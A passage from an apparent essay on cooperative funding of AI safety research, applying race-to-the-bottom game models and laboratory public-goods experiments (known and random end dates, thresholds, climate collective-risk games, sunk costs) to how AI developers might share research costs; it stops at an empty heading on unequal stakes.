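Economists have also questioned the theory behind full displacement. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) argues that assuming people care about their own gifts only for their effect on the total has untenable implications. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, shows that under this assumption the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows, which does not match what is known about charity. He concludes that donors must have other motives for giving. A company may want the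 publicity, which it does not get from someone else's grant.

Even without other motives, an outside contribution can displace less than its own amount, exactly that amount, or more when each contributor's valuation is known only to itself, as Barbieri and Malueg find. In industrial research, joint work may also make a firm's own work more productive. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both kinds of research in parallel, and the two reinforce each other because shared information helps with both. For two competing firms in the model, joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, with a higher share when spillovers are larger. A jointly funded safety method could similarly give each developer a reason to spend more on adapting it to its own models.

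In a more pessimistic version of the displacement argument, outside work that prevents small accidents may reduce the pressure for larger reforms, because visible accidents alarm the public and lead companies and governments to do more about safety. But this is an argument against safety research only if the small accidents stay small and governments respond to them well, and neither is certain. It also applies less to research aimed at later and more dangerous systems, because that research prevents few of today's accidents.

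### Five conditions for cooperation

Competition can affect more than who pays for research. It can also make a company neglect safety in order to release a model earlier. In 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* described this as a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety work to keep up with the others and all end up in roughly the same position with riskier systems. It lists five factors that make cooperation more likely:

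- high trust that others will cooperate
- large shared gains if everyone does
- low exposure if others do not
- little advantage from exploiting others' cooperation
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

For two firms, the factors can be put into one inequality. Let p be the probability that the other firm cooperates. A firm gets R if both cooperate, S if only it does, T if only the other does, and P if neither does. It should cooperate when

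pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Trust corresponds to p, and the other four factors correspond to a high R, a high S, a low T and a low P. With R = 10, S = −4, T = 12 and P = 0, the inequality fails for every p. Even a firm that is certain its partner will cooperate does better by defecting, so trust alone cannot make it cooperate. If T falls to 8, the firm cooperates when p is above two thirds. If S then rises to −1, because the firm loses less when its partner defects, the threshold falls to one third. If S stays at −4 and P falls to −2 instead, the threshold is one half.

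A joint research fund could change several of these numbers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* recommends collaboration on shared research and engineering problems as one of four ways to make cooperation more likely. A subscription game, which refunds pledges if the total falls short, directly lowers a firm's exposure. But a fund does little to reduce T if a company can contribute and still rush its own release. Very fast progress would make cooperation harder, because firms would have fewer chances to respond to one another and the game would be closer to a single round.

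### Models of the race

An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), restated by Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, formalizes the race to the bottom. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The firm with the highest c − s wins, so more safety slows a firm down. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if another firm does, where e measures how much it minds losing. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0.

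Suppose all capabilities are known and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its closest rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The rival would then get s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s from losing. The leader can therefore afford to raise its safety until these are equal, which gives

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. More competitors raise the risk because they shrink the leader's average margin. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5, the average risk is 79% with two firms and 88% with four.

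The model does not directly cover joint research, but a small extension can include it. Suppose a jointly funded method halves the speed that a firm gives up for each unit of safety. The rival now has to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader's safety level doubles to 0.5. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and its closest rival's from 0.05 to 0.1. Both gain, but the leader gains five times as much, so by Olson's reasoning it would probably pay for most of the research. The leader gives up as much speed as before, and all of the improvement goes into safety. Once safety reaches 1, however, further reductions in the speed lost per unit of safety only let the firms go faster.

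Bova and colleagues study a different remedy, in which every firm pledges to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the losers also value. If the winner donates half, and the firms regard these donations as 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.45 and both firms expect to gain. The pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign, so no firm risks being the only donor. However, a company that made such large profits might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

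More recent work often treats countries as the players. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. Each country can keep a baseline pace or accelerate and neglect risk. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks. If the risks are larger, the countries may still accelerate, but an agreement to keep the baseline pace becomes more stable.

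Some invented numbers show how both outcomes can happen. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first, and if a country that accelerated wins, both suffer harm C. If both keep to a baseline pace, each has an even chance of being first and an expected payoff of 7. Accelerating alone gives a country an expected payoff of 8.8 − 0.8C, which is more than 7 if C is below 2.25. Both then accelerate, and each has an expected payoff of 7 − C. If C is between 2.25 and 9, each country accelerates only if it expects the other to. An agreement can then hold without penalties, as long as each country believes the other will keep it.

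Abraham and colleagues' model leaves out companies' tactics and assumes that exactly one country succeeds, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. Gan's 2026 model is closer because its players are labs, and a catastrophe at any one of them harms them all. This corresponds to a large C, where the main obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the others will do. Research that convinces every developer of the same risk could then be valuable even if it did not make any AI model safer.

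The conclusions about racing depend on a substantial prize for coming first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* itself points out that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that AI development may have no finish line. It also notes that drug companies have reasons to hurry, but liability and regulation limit how far they cut safety. If similar rules made unsafe releases expensive for AI developers, T would fall and each firm would value safety research more, though the firms would still have to agree on who pays for it.

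## Laboratory experiments on known and unknown end dates

Backward induction predicts that selfish players will give nothing to a continuous good in any round if they all know which round is the last. Economists have tested this prediction since the 1980s, mostly by having students play the voluntary contribution mechanism for about ten rounds. Giving declines over the rounds, but some students usually still give in the last one.

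### Ten rounds with a known end

For *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) recruited 70 students from introductory economics courses at the University of Michigan to play in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player received 50 tokens. A token was worth one cent if kept, and the marginal per capita return on tokens given to the group was 0.5. Players saw only the group's total and could not talk.

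Thirty of the players, the Partners, stayed in the same group throughout. A computer reshuffled the other 40, the Strangers, after every round, so a Stranger could not hope to encourage the same people to give later.

| Round | Partners' average gift | Strangers' average gift | Partners giving nothing | Strangers giving nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 17% | 15% |
| 5 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 33% | 15% |
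| 9 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 70% | 43% |

Even in round 10, the last round, only two of the six Partner groups gave nothing. Nine Partners gave tokens in that round, an average of 19.4 each. Five of them had given nothing in some earlier round, so they probably understood that keeping the tokens paid more.

Partners' gifts fell by 7.9 tokens in the last round, and Strangers' by only 1.8. This is what we would expect if some Partners had been giving partly to keep the others giving, and stopped when that could no longer work. Andreoni rejected this explanation because it also implies that Partners should give more than Strangers before the end, but they gave less in every round.

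Later experiments have not settled whether Partners give more than Strangers. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists 13 comparisons. Partners gave more in five, Strangers gave more in four, and four showed no difference. The explanation Andreoni and Croson find most compelling, from work by Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey, is that reshuffling makes people's choices more erratic without changing what they want, so either Partners or Strangers can end up giving more.

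Andreoni's subjects gave a typical amount at the start, since *Unraveling Public Good Games* reports that players in single-round games give 40% to 60% of what they have. Final contributions vary more. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* reports that contributions fall to near zero as a known end approaches, but Andreoni's Strangers still gave 24% of their tokens in round 10. John Ledyard's survey of the field, *Public Goods* (1997), warns that many factors interact in unknown ways and concludes that "Nothing is known for sure." The experiments support the prediction that voluntary giving to a joint fund will decline, but they are a poor guide to how much people will still give at the end.

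### Restarting the game

Andreoni also tested whether players give less over time because they learn that keeping tokens earns them more. After the tenth round of his second session, he surprised the 35 players by announcing another ten rounds. He stopped after three because he had no money for more. If learning explained the decline, the announcement should not have changed how much they gave.

Partners' average gift returned to within 0.2 tokens of its first-round level and stayed close to the original pattern for the next two rounds. Six of the 15 Partners gave exactly what they had given in round 1. Strangers' gifts rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but had fallen to 5.3 two rounds later.

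Rachel Croson repeated the experiment with groups of four in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996). Her Partners gave more than her Strangers from the start, but the restart again had a much larger effect on Partners. She concluded that her results fit strategic giving but not simple learning. Inexperience does not seem to explain the effect either, since Andreoni cites a two-player experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which it persisted after 25 repetitions.

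People outside the laboratory respond to fresh starts too. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* follows groups of borrowers through several loan cycles. Within a cycle, their financial contribution rate fell by an average of 0.64% per round. At the start of the next cycle it rose by 4.24%, enough to offset more than six rounds of decline. It rose even in groups whose membership had not changed.

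This suggests dividing a long joint fund into shorter ones. Andreoni's Partners gave an average of 16.6 tokens over ten rounds. If they had played two blocks of five rounds and given only 5.8 tokens in the last round of each, the average would have been 18.6. However, his players did not know that a restart was coming, and firms that expected one might behave differently. *Not just like starting over* (Brandts, Rott and Solà, 2015) suggests that natural landmarks such as a new week or season can create a sense of a new beginning. A new financial year, which everyone would know about in advance, might do the same for a company.

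### Disappointment or confusion

Many players seem to be conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more. *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) explains how this causes contributions to decline. Conditional cooperators who see or believe that others are free-riding give less, which leads other conditional cooperators to give less too.

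For example, suppose three of the four developers give whatever the group's average was in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 5 units each, the average is 3.75, so they each give 3.75 in the second round and 2.8 in the third. By the tenth round they each give less than 0.4, although none of the three is selfish or has thought about when the fund closes. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson also attribute the decline mainly to early contributors who become discouraged by free-riders.

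The rival explanation is that players misunderstand the game at first and then learn how to earn more. Andreoni and Croson describe a 1995 experiment in which Andreoni paid some players according to how their earnings ranked against other players'. Giving tokens to the group can only lower a player's rank, so anyone who gave under this rule was presumably confused. Andreoni compared these players with others paid under the usual rule and attributed at least a third of cooperation to confusion and at least 43% to a taste for cooperating.

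More recent work attributes more of the decline to confusion. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) compared the two explanations across 237 public-goods games and found that learning from one's own payoffs fitted best. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) notes that most experiments show players both what others gave and what they themselves earned, so either could cause the decline. It separated the two kinds of information in a study of 616 people in Switzerland and also found self-interested learning more important.

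Learning alone can't explain why Partners returned to their first-round level of giving after a restart, so both explanations are probably partly right. Confusion matters less for companies, whose finance departments can work out that each unit given returns only 0.4. If at least a third of giving comes from confusion, players who understood the game would start by giving a third of their endowment or less, instead of half.

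### Removing the known last round

Neither explanation requires anyone to reason back from the last round, so giving should decline even when nobody knows which round that is. González, Güth and Levati (2005), in *When does the game end?*, tested this in repeated public-goods experiments in which players did not all know the exact end date. Average contributions did not change significantly, but end-game effects became less frequent when players had different information about the end date.

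In theory, uncertainty about the end could increase cooperation much more. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible, but players may not find the cooperative equilibrium. An organiser who kept a fund's closing date secret might therefore avoid a collapse in contributions in the last quarter without raising much more money overall.

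In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó compared fixed and random endings in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. He matched the expected lengths of the games, so a fixed four-round game corresponds to one with a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) report in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* that players in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated significantly less when the ending was fixed, in the first round as well as the last.

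*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports cooperation rates for Dal Bó's fixed-length games. In one version of the four-round game, first-round cooperation fell from 44% the first time people played it to 32% the last time, and last-round cooperation fell from 25% to 8%. With slightly different payoffs, first-round cooperation fell from 37% to 34% and last-round cooperation from 20% to 12%.

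The advantage of a random ending seems to shrink when the players have already played many rounds together. Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace had pairs play 22 rounds before the different ending rules took effect and found no significant difference in cooperation.

In *An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games*, Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017) compared fixed and random endings in the voluntary contribution mechanism, which is closer to a joint fund. As players completed more sequences of rounds, they came to give much less in the last round of a fixed sequence than in the last round of a random one. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the ending rule affected cooperation overall. A random closing date therefore looks useful mainly when the final payments matter a great deal, for example when a research team needs them to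 finish its work.

### Experience brings the breakdown forward

People who play the same finite game many times might learn backward induction from experience. Previous studies disagreed about this: with practice, players began to defect earlier in some studies and later in others. Embrey and colleagues re-analysed data on 340 people from five experiments and then ran their own. Undergraduates at New York University played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds, and a computer paired them at random for each match.

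In every round, each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22 in the easy version. In the difficult version, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5.

Take the easy eight-round match. If your partner cooperates for as long as you do, cooperating throughout earns 8 × 51 = 408 points, while always defecting earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336. If your partner always defects, cooperating in the first round costs you 17 points. Comparing only these two plans, you should cooperate if

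72p > 17(1 − p)

where p is the probability that your partner is the cooperative kind. This holds when p is above 19%. The table gives the same minimum for each version, along with how often people cooperated.

| Version | Minimum p | First round, matches 1–15 | First round, matches 16–30 | Last round, matches 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
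| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

With practice, people in the eight-round matches cooperated more in the first round, but almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version. Embrey and colleagues explain this by the strategies people learn. At first, many players switch between cooperating and defecting. Later, most settle on a cut-off round. They cooperate until then, as long as their partner does, and defect from that round on. This shift increases cooperation in the early rounds.

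Once most people use cut-offs, cooperation begins to unravel from the end. If your partner will defect from round 7, you do best to defect from round 6. In the easy eight-round matches, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier with every ten matches of experience. The earlier studies disagreed because they had captured different mixtures of learning to use cut-offs and learning to defect earlier.

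Unravelling can be extremely slow. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each player learned and used the results to simulate up to 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after long experience, although it was declining. In the other three versions, overall cooperation soon fell below 10%. AI developers have had very few joint funds to practise on, so they should behave more like players in their first match than in their thirtieth. For them, the payoffs probably matter more than reasoning backwards from the last round.

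### Playing against a clock

Bigoni and colleagues removed the rounds. In their prisoner's dilemmas, 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could change their action about six times a second. Each person played 23 games, each against a different partner. The two players each earned 1 point per second while both cooperated and nothing while both defected. A player who defected alone earned 2 points per second, and the other lost 2. The table shows the average share of time that people spent cooperating.

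| Length of game | Fixed ending | Random ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds (on average if random) | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds (on average if random) | 63.3% | 52.3% |

In the short games, people cooperated more with a fixed ending, the opposite of what Dal Bó found with separate rounds. Cooperation still collapsed near the end of the fixed games, but the collapse came later as people gained experience. In the 60-second games, it came 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds in the last five. In the 20-second games, it moved from 7.4 seconds before the end to 3.8.

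Fast reactions make early defection unprofitable. A cooperative player took roughly 1.5 seconds to respond to a defector, so defecting earned about 3 points in total before both players stopped earning points. Cooperating for another 3 seconds would have earned the same amount, so defecting against someone who would have cooperated to the end earned more only in about the last 3 seconds. Bigoni and colleagues add that a game in continuous time has no last round from which to reason backwards.

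The low figure for short random games has a different cause. Some of these games ended after a few seconds, when defecting had paid well, so people took longer to discover that cooperation usually earned more. By the last five games, an estimated 15% of players in this condition always defected, compared with 1% to 7% in the others. Bigoni and colleagues also ran a treatment with the same varying lengths but told players each length in advance. Both the variation and the unpredictability slowed the spread of cooperation, and unpredictability had the larger effect.

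The relevant measure is a player's reaction time as a share of the game's length. If a developer needs three months to change its research budget, a quarter of a one-year fund's term passes before it can respond to a partner that has stopped paying, which is equivalent to a 15-second delay in a 60-second game. The experiments with separate rounds are therefore a better guide to such a fund than the continuous-time ones, even if the organiser updates the total every day. The number of contributors also matters. In a public-goods experiment by Gary Charness and others, continuous time helped cooperation in groups of four somewhat less than it did in the two-player games.

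In experiments by Robert Dorsey (1992) and Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2001), players watched a running display of contributions and could change their own until time ran out. One rule let them raise or lower their contribution, and another let them only raise it. In Kurzban's experiment, giving held up best when players could only raise their contributions and could see the lowest contribution in the group. This combination protects contributors because nobody can withdraw at the last second and a free-rider is easy to notice.

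Whether giving clusters at the end depends on what a late payment can achieve. In the example of the four developers, giving a unit costs the giver 0.6 after its own return. A selfish developer therefore gives a unit only if this leads the other three to add more than 1.5 units between them, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. For a continuous good, strategic giving should come early, while the others still have time to respond, and late giving should come from developers that waited to match the others or have motives besides profit. If developers can lower their pledges, withdrawals should cluster at the end. A rush of late giving is more likely when one payment can complete a threshold project.

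### Which explanations survive

These experiments contradict full unravelling among inexperienced players, who start with some cooperation and do not all fall to zero. But cooperation drops sharply in the last round or the last few seconds of most games with a known end, so the experiments do not show that the end date is irrelevant.

*Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2006) shows that a mixture of selfish and reciprocal players can produce the whole pattern, even if everyone knows which players are selfish. Selfish players give early because it leads reciprocal players to give later, and this incentive weakens as the end approaches. Suppose each unit a selfish developer gives leads the other three to give an extra 0.2 units each, or 0.6 units together, in every later round. The selfish developer needs more than 1.5 units in return, so it gives only while at least three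 rounds remain after the current one. In a ten-round game, it stops after round 7. If the organiser then announces another ten rounds, the developer has a reason to start giving again, which matches the restart effect.

Reputation could have a similar effect when players do not know each other's types, because a selfish player may imitate a cooperator so that its partners keep cooperating. The evidence is mixed. This explanation fits Croson's results better than Andreoni's, and when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, unravelling sped up only a little. Andreoni and Croson note that people learn the value of a good reputation, but only after playing many finite games. A developer in its first joint fund may not have learned this, though it will have dealt with the same rivals elsewhere.

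Limited foresight explains some of the behaviour. *Unraveling Public Good Games* finds that players expect about the same contributions in every period and do not anticipate a drop at the end. People may not foresee the drop until they have experienced it. The number of rounds they would have to reason back through does not seem to be the obstacle, although this is a common explanation for why people cooperate more in long games. In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, the difficult eight-round match and the easy four-round match require the same minimum p, and first-round cooperation was similar in both.

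Some players may also settle for a strategy that is nearly the best. In the easy eight-round matches, several of the most popular strategies were more cooperative than the optimal one but earned only slightly less. A company might try harder to find the best strategy if the last few per cent were worth millions of dollars.

### Students, small stakes and companies

Andreoni's players could earn $5 by keeping all their tokens for ten rounds, and Embrey and colleagues paid between about $12 and $35 for a session. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson cite evidence that the size of the stakes matters little within one culture if every payoff grows in proportion. That evidence covers amounts a laboratory can afford, and a research budget of $10 million is far outside that range.

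Giving also differs widely between cultures. In the single-round experiments from small-scale societies that Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson review, average giving ranged from 22% among self-sufficient family farmers to 65% in close-knit communities that pool food. But the decline over repeated rounds seems to occur across cultures, so it is safer to expect a decline among companies than any particular level of giving.

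Unlike the students in these experiments, who spend their own money and decide alone within a few minutes, company managers spend shareholders' money and have to justify their decisions to each other. Managers should make fewer mistakes about the payoffs, which would reduce giving. But they can recognise a partner that stopped paying and hold it to account in later dealings.

Developers may also believe that the survival of the whole industry is at stake. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* reports an experiment in which entire groups risked elimination. Giving stayed above 80% in every round, while players in the other three conditions started by giving just under half and gave less over time. The risk of an AI accident could have a similar effect on developers if they expected the public to blame all of them. However, the players knew the threat was real,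 whereas developers disagree about how likely such an accident is.

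## Laboratory experiments on thresholds, sunk payments and unequal stakes

In the voluntary contribution mechanism, giving usually drops as a known end approaches. Threshold projects can give people a reason to pay late, because a payment that completes the project can be worth much more to the payer than it costs. In laboratory experiments, some groups reach their target, but many stop just short of it.

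### One round or four

Marx and Matthews predict that dividing contributions into rounds helps only if the benefit jumps at completion. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund tested this in *Giving Little by Little* (2007) with groups of three students in Pittsburgh. Each player had six chips worth 10 cents apiece. A chip given to the group paid 5 cents to every player, and the project was complete at 12 chips. In some versions, completion also paid each player a 10-cent bonus.

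With the bonus, a player should give at most two chips to complete the project in a single round, so three players can raise only six of the 12 chips needed. With four rounds, in one equilibrium each player gives one chip per round and everyone stops if the total falls behind. A player who follows this plan earns 90 cents, while one who stops giving earns between 70 and 85 cents, depending on the round. Without the bonus, selfish players should give nothing, however many rounds there are.

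Sixty students played each version 15 times with changing partners, which produced 300 group results per version.

| Version | Reached 12 chips | Stopped at 10 or 11 chips | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round, bonus | 0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Four rounds, bonus | 38 | 49 | 6.5 |
| One round, no bonus | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 18 | 29 | 5.2 |

As predicted, no group with the bonus completed the project when the game had one round, and some did when it had four. But playing four rounds also raised giving without the bonus, and this increase was not significantly smaller than the increase with it. The bonus led more groups to finish. However, if players had understood why it mattered, they should have given more with the bonus than without it in the last round, when a couple of chips each could complete the project. In groups that had at least six chips by then, players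 gave an average of 0.38 chips with the bonus and 0.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An older explanation, suggested by the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960, is that small steps let each side test the other's good faith at little risk. Players did respond to each other in the four-round game with the bonus, giving 38% of the time if their partners had just given something and 14% of the time if not. Duffy and colleagues then ran another version with four rounds and no bonus, in which players did not see the group's total until the end. The average total was 4.2 chips, still well above the one-round result and not clearly different from the 5.2 chips given when players could see the total. Schelling's explanation therefore can't account for most of the increase either.

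Mistakes might explain why splitting contributions into four rounds helped these students. In a typical round, between 10% and 15% of players gave something even when their partners had just given nothing, and four rounds gave them four chances to do so. Since the selfish choice is usually to give nothing, mistakes can only raise the total. Companies would probably make fewer mistakes, so splitting a joint fund into instalments may help them less.

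Despite the bonus, 49 groups stopped at 10 or 11 chips. At 11 chips, one more would have cost a player 10 cents and returned 15. At 10 chips, two more would have cost 20 cents and returned 20. But the players made their last payments simultaneously, so none of them knew how much would be missing. The organiser of a joint fund could avoid some near misses like these by asking one named firm to cover any shortfall at the end.

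Choi, Gale and Kariv (2008), in *Sequential equilibrium in monotone games*, studied games in which players move simultaneously and cannot take back what they have committed. According to Duffy and colleagues, Choi and colleagues also found that people gave more when they could contribute over several rounds. These games have so many equilibria that the theory predicts little by itself, so Choi and colleagues looked at equilibria in which all players follow the same rule and respond only to the current state of the game. Several key features of these equilibria matched the data, and a version that allowed for mistakes came close to how people chose. This gives some support to models in which firms consider only how much funding is still needed and how much time is left.

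People are more tempted to wait if later contributors pay less. Sarkar, in *On delays in project completion with cost reduction*, gives the example of accusing a corrupt official, where each new accuser takes less risk than the one before. In the paper's experiment, each player decided whether and when to make a single irrevocable payment before a deadline, and the project lost value over time. When earlier payments made later ones cheaper, groups took longer to finish. Groups also completed the project much less often than might have been expected. A joint research fund could have the same problem if the first developer to join bears the legal costs of setting it up. The organiser could split those costs equally among all the developers, including those that join later.

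### A target and a shared loss

Some safety research is meant to prevent a disaster that would hurt every developer. The experiments closest to this situation were designed with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

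Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. The incentives explain much of this. A player who pays €2 every round keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only the 90% risk gave groups a clear reason to pay, and half of them still failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst possible result because they paid almost the full cost and still faced the loss.

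Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, repeated the game with 240 students in Magdeburg at a risk of 50% and added two features. First, a computer chose the payments in the first three rounds. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so the "poor" players entered round 4 with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. Every group then had €36 in its account and seven rounds to raise the other €84. Second, players in half of the groups could make non-binding pledges about their future payments after rounds 3 and 7.

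| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, these results are imprecise. If inequality made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 5 and 2 would still appear about one time in six. The pledges were fairly accurate. After round 7, equal groups pledged an average of €29.6 for the last three rounds and paid €30, while unequal groups pledged €32.6 and paid €31.8. Players could also see immediately from the pledges whether their plans added up to €120. An organiser could collect non-binding pledges from AI developers at almost no cost before asking for money.

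A group could raise up to €24 a round, so it could have paid nothing until round 7 and still reached the target. But groups that started slowly tended to fail. Members of successful groups paid an average of €1.92 in round 4, compared with €1.25 in failing groups. Even the successful groups were slightly behind the €2 average they needed, so they made up some ground later. This pattern does not prove that early payments cause success, since people who are willing to pay early may also be more willing to pay later.

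An extra payment at the end can make sense even for someone who has already paid a full share. Suppose a player has €20 left and the group is €4 short in the last round. If the player pays the €4, they keep €16 for certain. If nobody pays, they have an even chance of losing the €20, so they keep €10 on average. In general, a player should be willing to pay up to half of their remaining savings to complete the project, but should stop paying if the target is out of reach. Unequal groups were bad at stopping, and without pledges, those that failed had paid €15 more on average than the equal groups that failed.

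*Evolutionary Dynamics* simulates the same kind of game over many generations, with successful strategies becoming more common. The players come to pay their fair share as late as possible. Students who play only once can't count on strangers to catch up at the end, which is probably why starting late worked out badly for them. AI developers in their first joint fund are in a similar position to these students.

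### When nobody knows the target

In these games, everyone knew that €120 was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that fear of crossing a known threshold made groups almost certain to cooperate enough to avoid it, even when they were unsure how bad the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

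The four developers and their testing facility show why. Each values the finished facility at 40. If it costs exactly 100 and they have raised 99, the last unit is worth 40 to whoever pays it. Suppose instead that the cost is equally likely to be any amount between 60 and 140, and nobody learns it until the money is spent. Once they have raised 60, each further unit increases the chance of completion by 1/80, so it is worth 40/80 = 0.5 to the developer that pays it and 2 to all four together. Because the unit costs the payer 1, free-riding is again each developer's best choice, as in the voluntary contribution mechanism.

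If the cost lies between 90 and 110, a unit paid after the first 90 raises the chance of completion by 1/20, which is worth 2 to a firm that values completion at 40. In this example, a firm has a selfish reason to keep paying within the range only if the range is narrower than the firm's valuation.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* tested whether reducing uncertainty about the threshold helps, using 40 groups in a game like Milinski's with a 90% risk of loss. Some groups received a warning partway through that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing it to within 10% of the threshold encouraged cooperation, though not reliably, while narrowing it to within 30% did not. Few research projects have cost estimates accurate to within 10%, so developers might do better to fund a small study of the cost first, or to divide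 the research into stages whose costs are easier to predict.

### Money already spent

People sometimes continue a project because they have already spent a lot on it, even though finishing it would cost more than it is worth to them. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy. In a shared project, earlier payments also reduce the amount left to pay, which can make continuing a sensible choice, so the two reasons for continuing are easy to confuse.

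The two climate experiments show how hard it is to distinguish the sunk-cost fallacy from a response to changed incentives. At a 50% risk, only one of Milinski's ten groups reached the target, compared with five of the ten equal groups that played without pledges in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues. The main difference was that the computer had already made each player in those equal groups pay €6. This could have triggered the fallacy, but it also changed the incentives. At the start of Milinski's game, a player could expect €20 whether everyone paid a fair share or nobody paid. After the forced payments, a player could expect €17 if nobody paid any more and €20 if everyone paid €2 a round. The forced rounds may also have made €2 look like the normal amount to pay.

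A cleaner test would compare these players with others who start with €34 each, have seven rounds and need to raise €84. Both groups would face the same choices and payoffs, but only one would have money sunk in the project. If that group paid more, a smaller remaining bill or a difference in wealth could not explain it. The experimenters would still have to make sure that both groups saw €2 as an equally normal contribution.

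The unequal groups provide some evidence against a strong sunk-cost effect. The poor players had €12 sunk in the project and the rich had nothing. If sunk money made people keep paying, the poor should have paid more than the rich in the remaining rounds, but in successful groups the poor paid about €8 each and the rich about €20. However, the poor had less money left and could reasonably feel that they had done their part. People may also feel less attached to money that a computer spent for them. In Duffy and colleagues' four-round games, players chose every payment and gave less often as the rounds went on.

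People can also give up on a shared project too early. In two experiments in Jena, pairs worked in rounds on a joint project. Neither partner could see the other's effort, and either could leave at any time to work alone and come back later. Crosetto and colleagues found that people left even when they believed their partner was working hard enough to make staying more profitable. When people could earn more alone, more partnerships broke down and total earnings fell.

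Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, found that people left partnerships too often partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave. Making it costlier to leave raised total earnings and kept more partnerships going, but it did not make people cooperate more within the partnerships that survived. Work done in one round did not carry over to the next, so leaving wasted no earlier work, and we can't infer from these experiments whether people would abandon a half-finished facility. The results do suggest that a joint fund should require members to give notice before they withdraw, so that each developer has less reason to leave for fear that the others are about to.

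### Unequal stakes and the last payment

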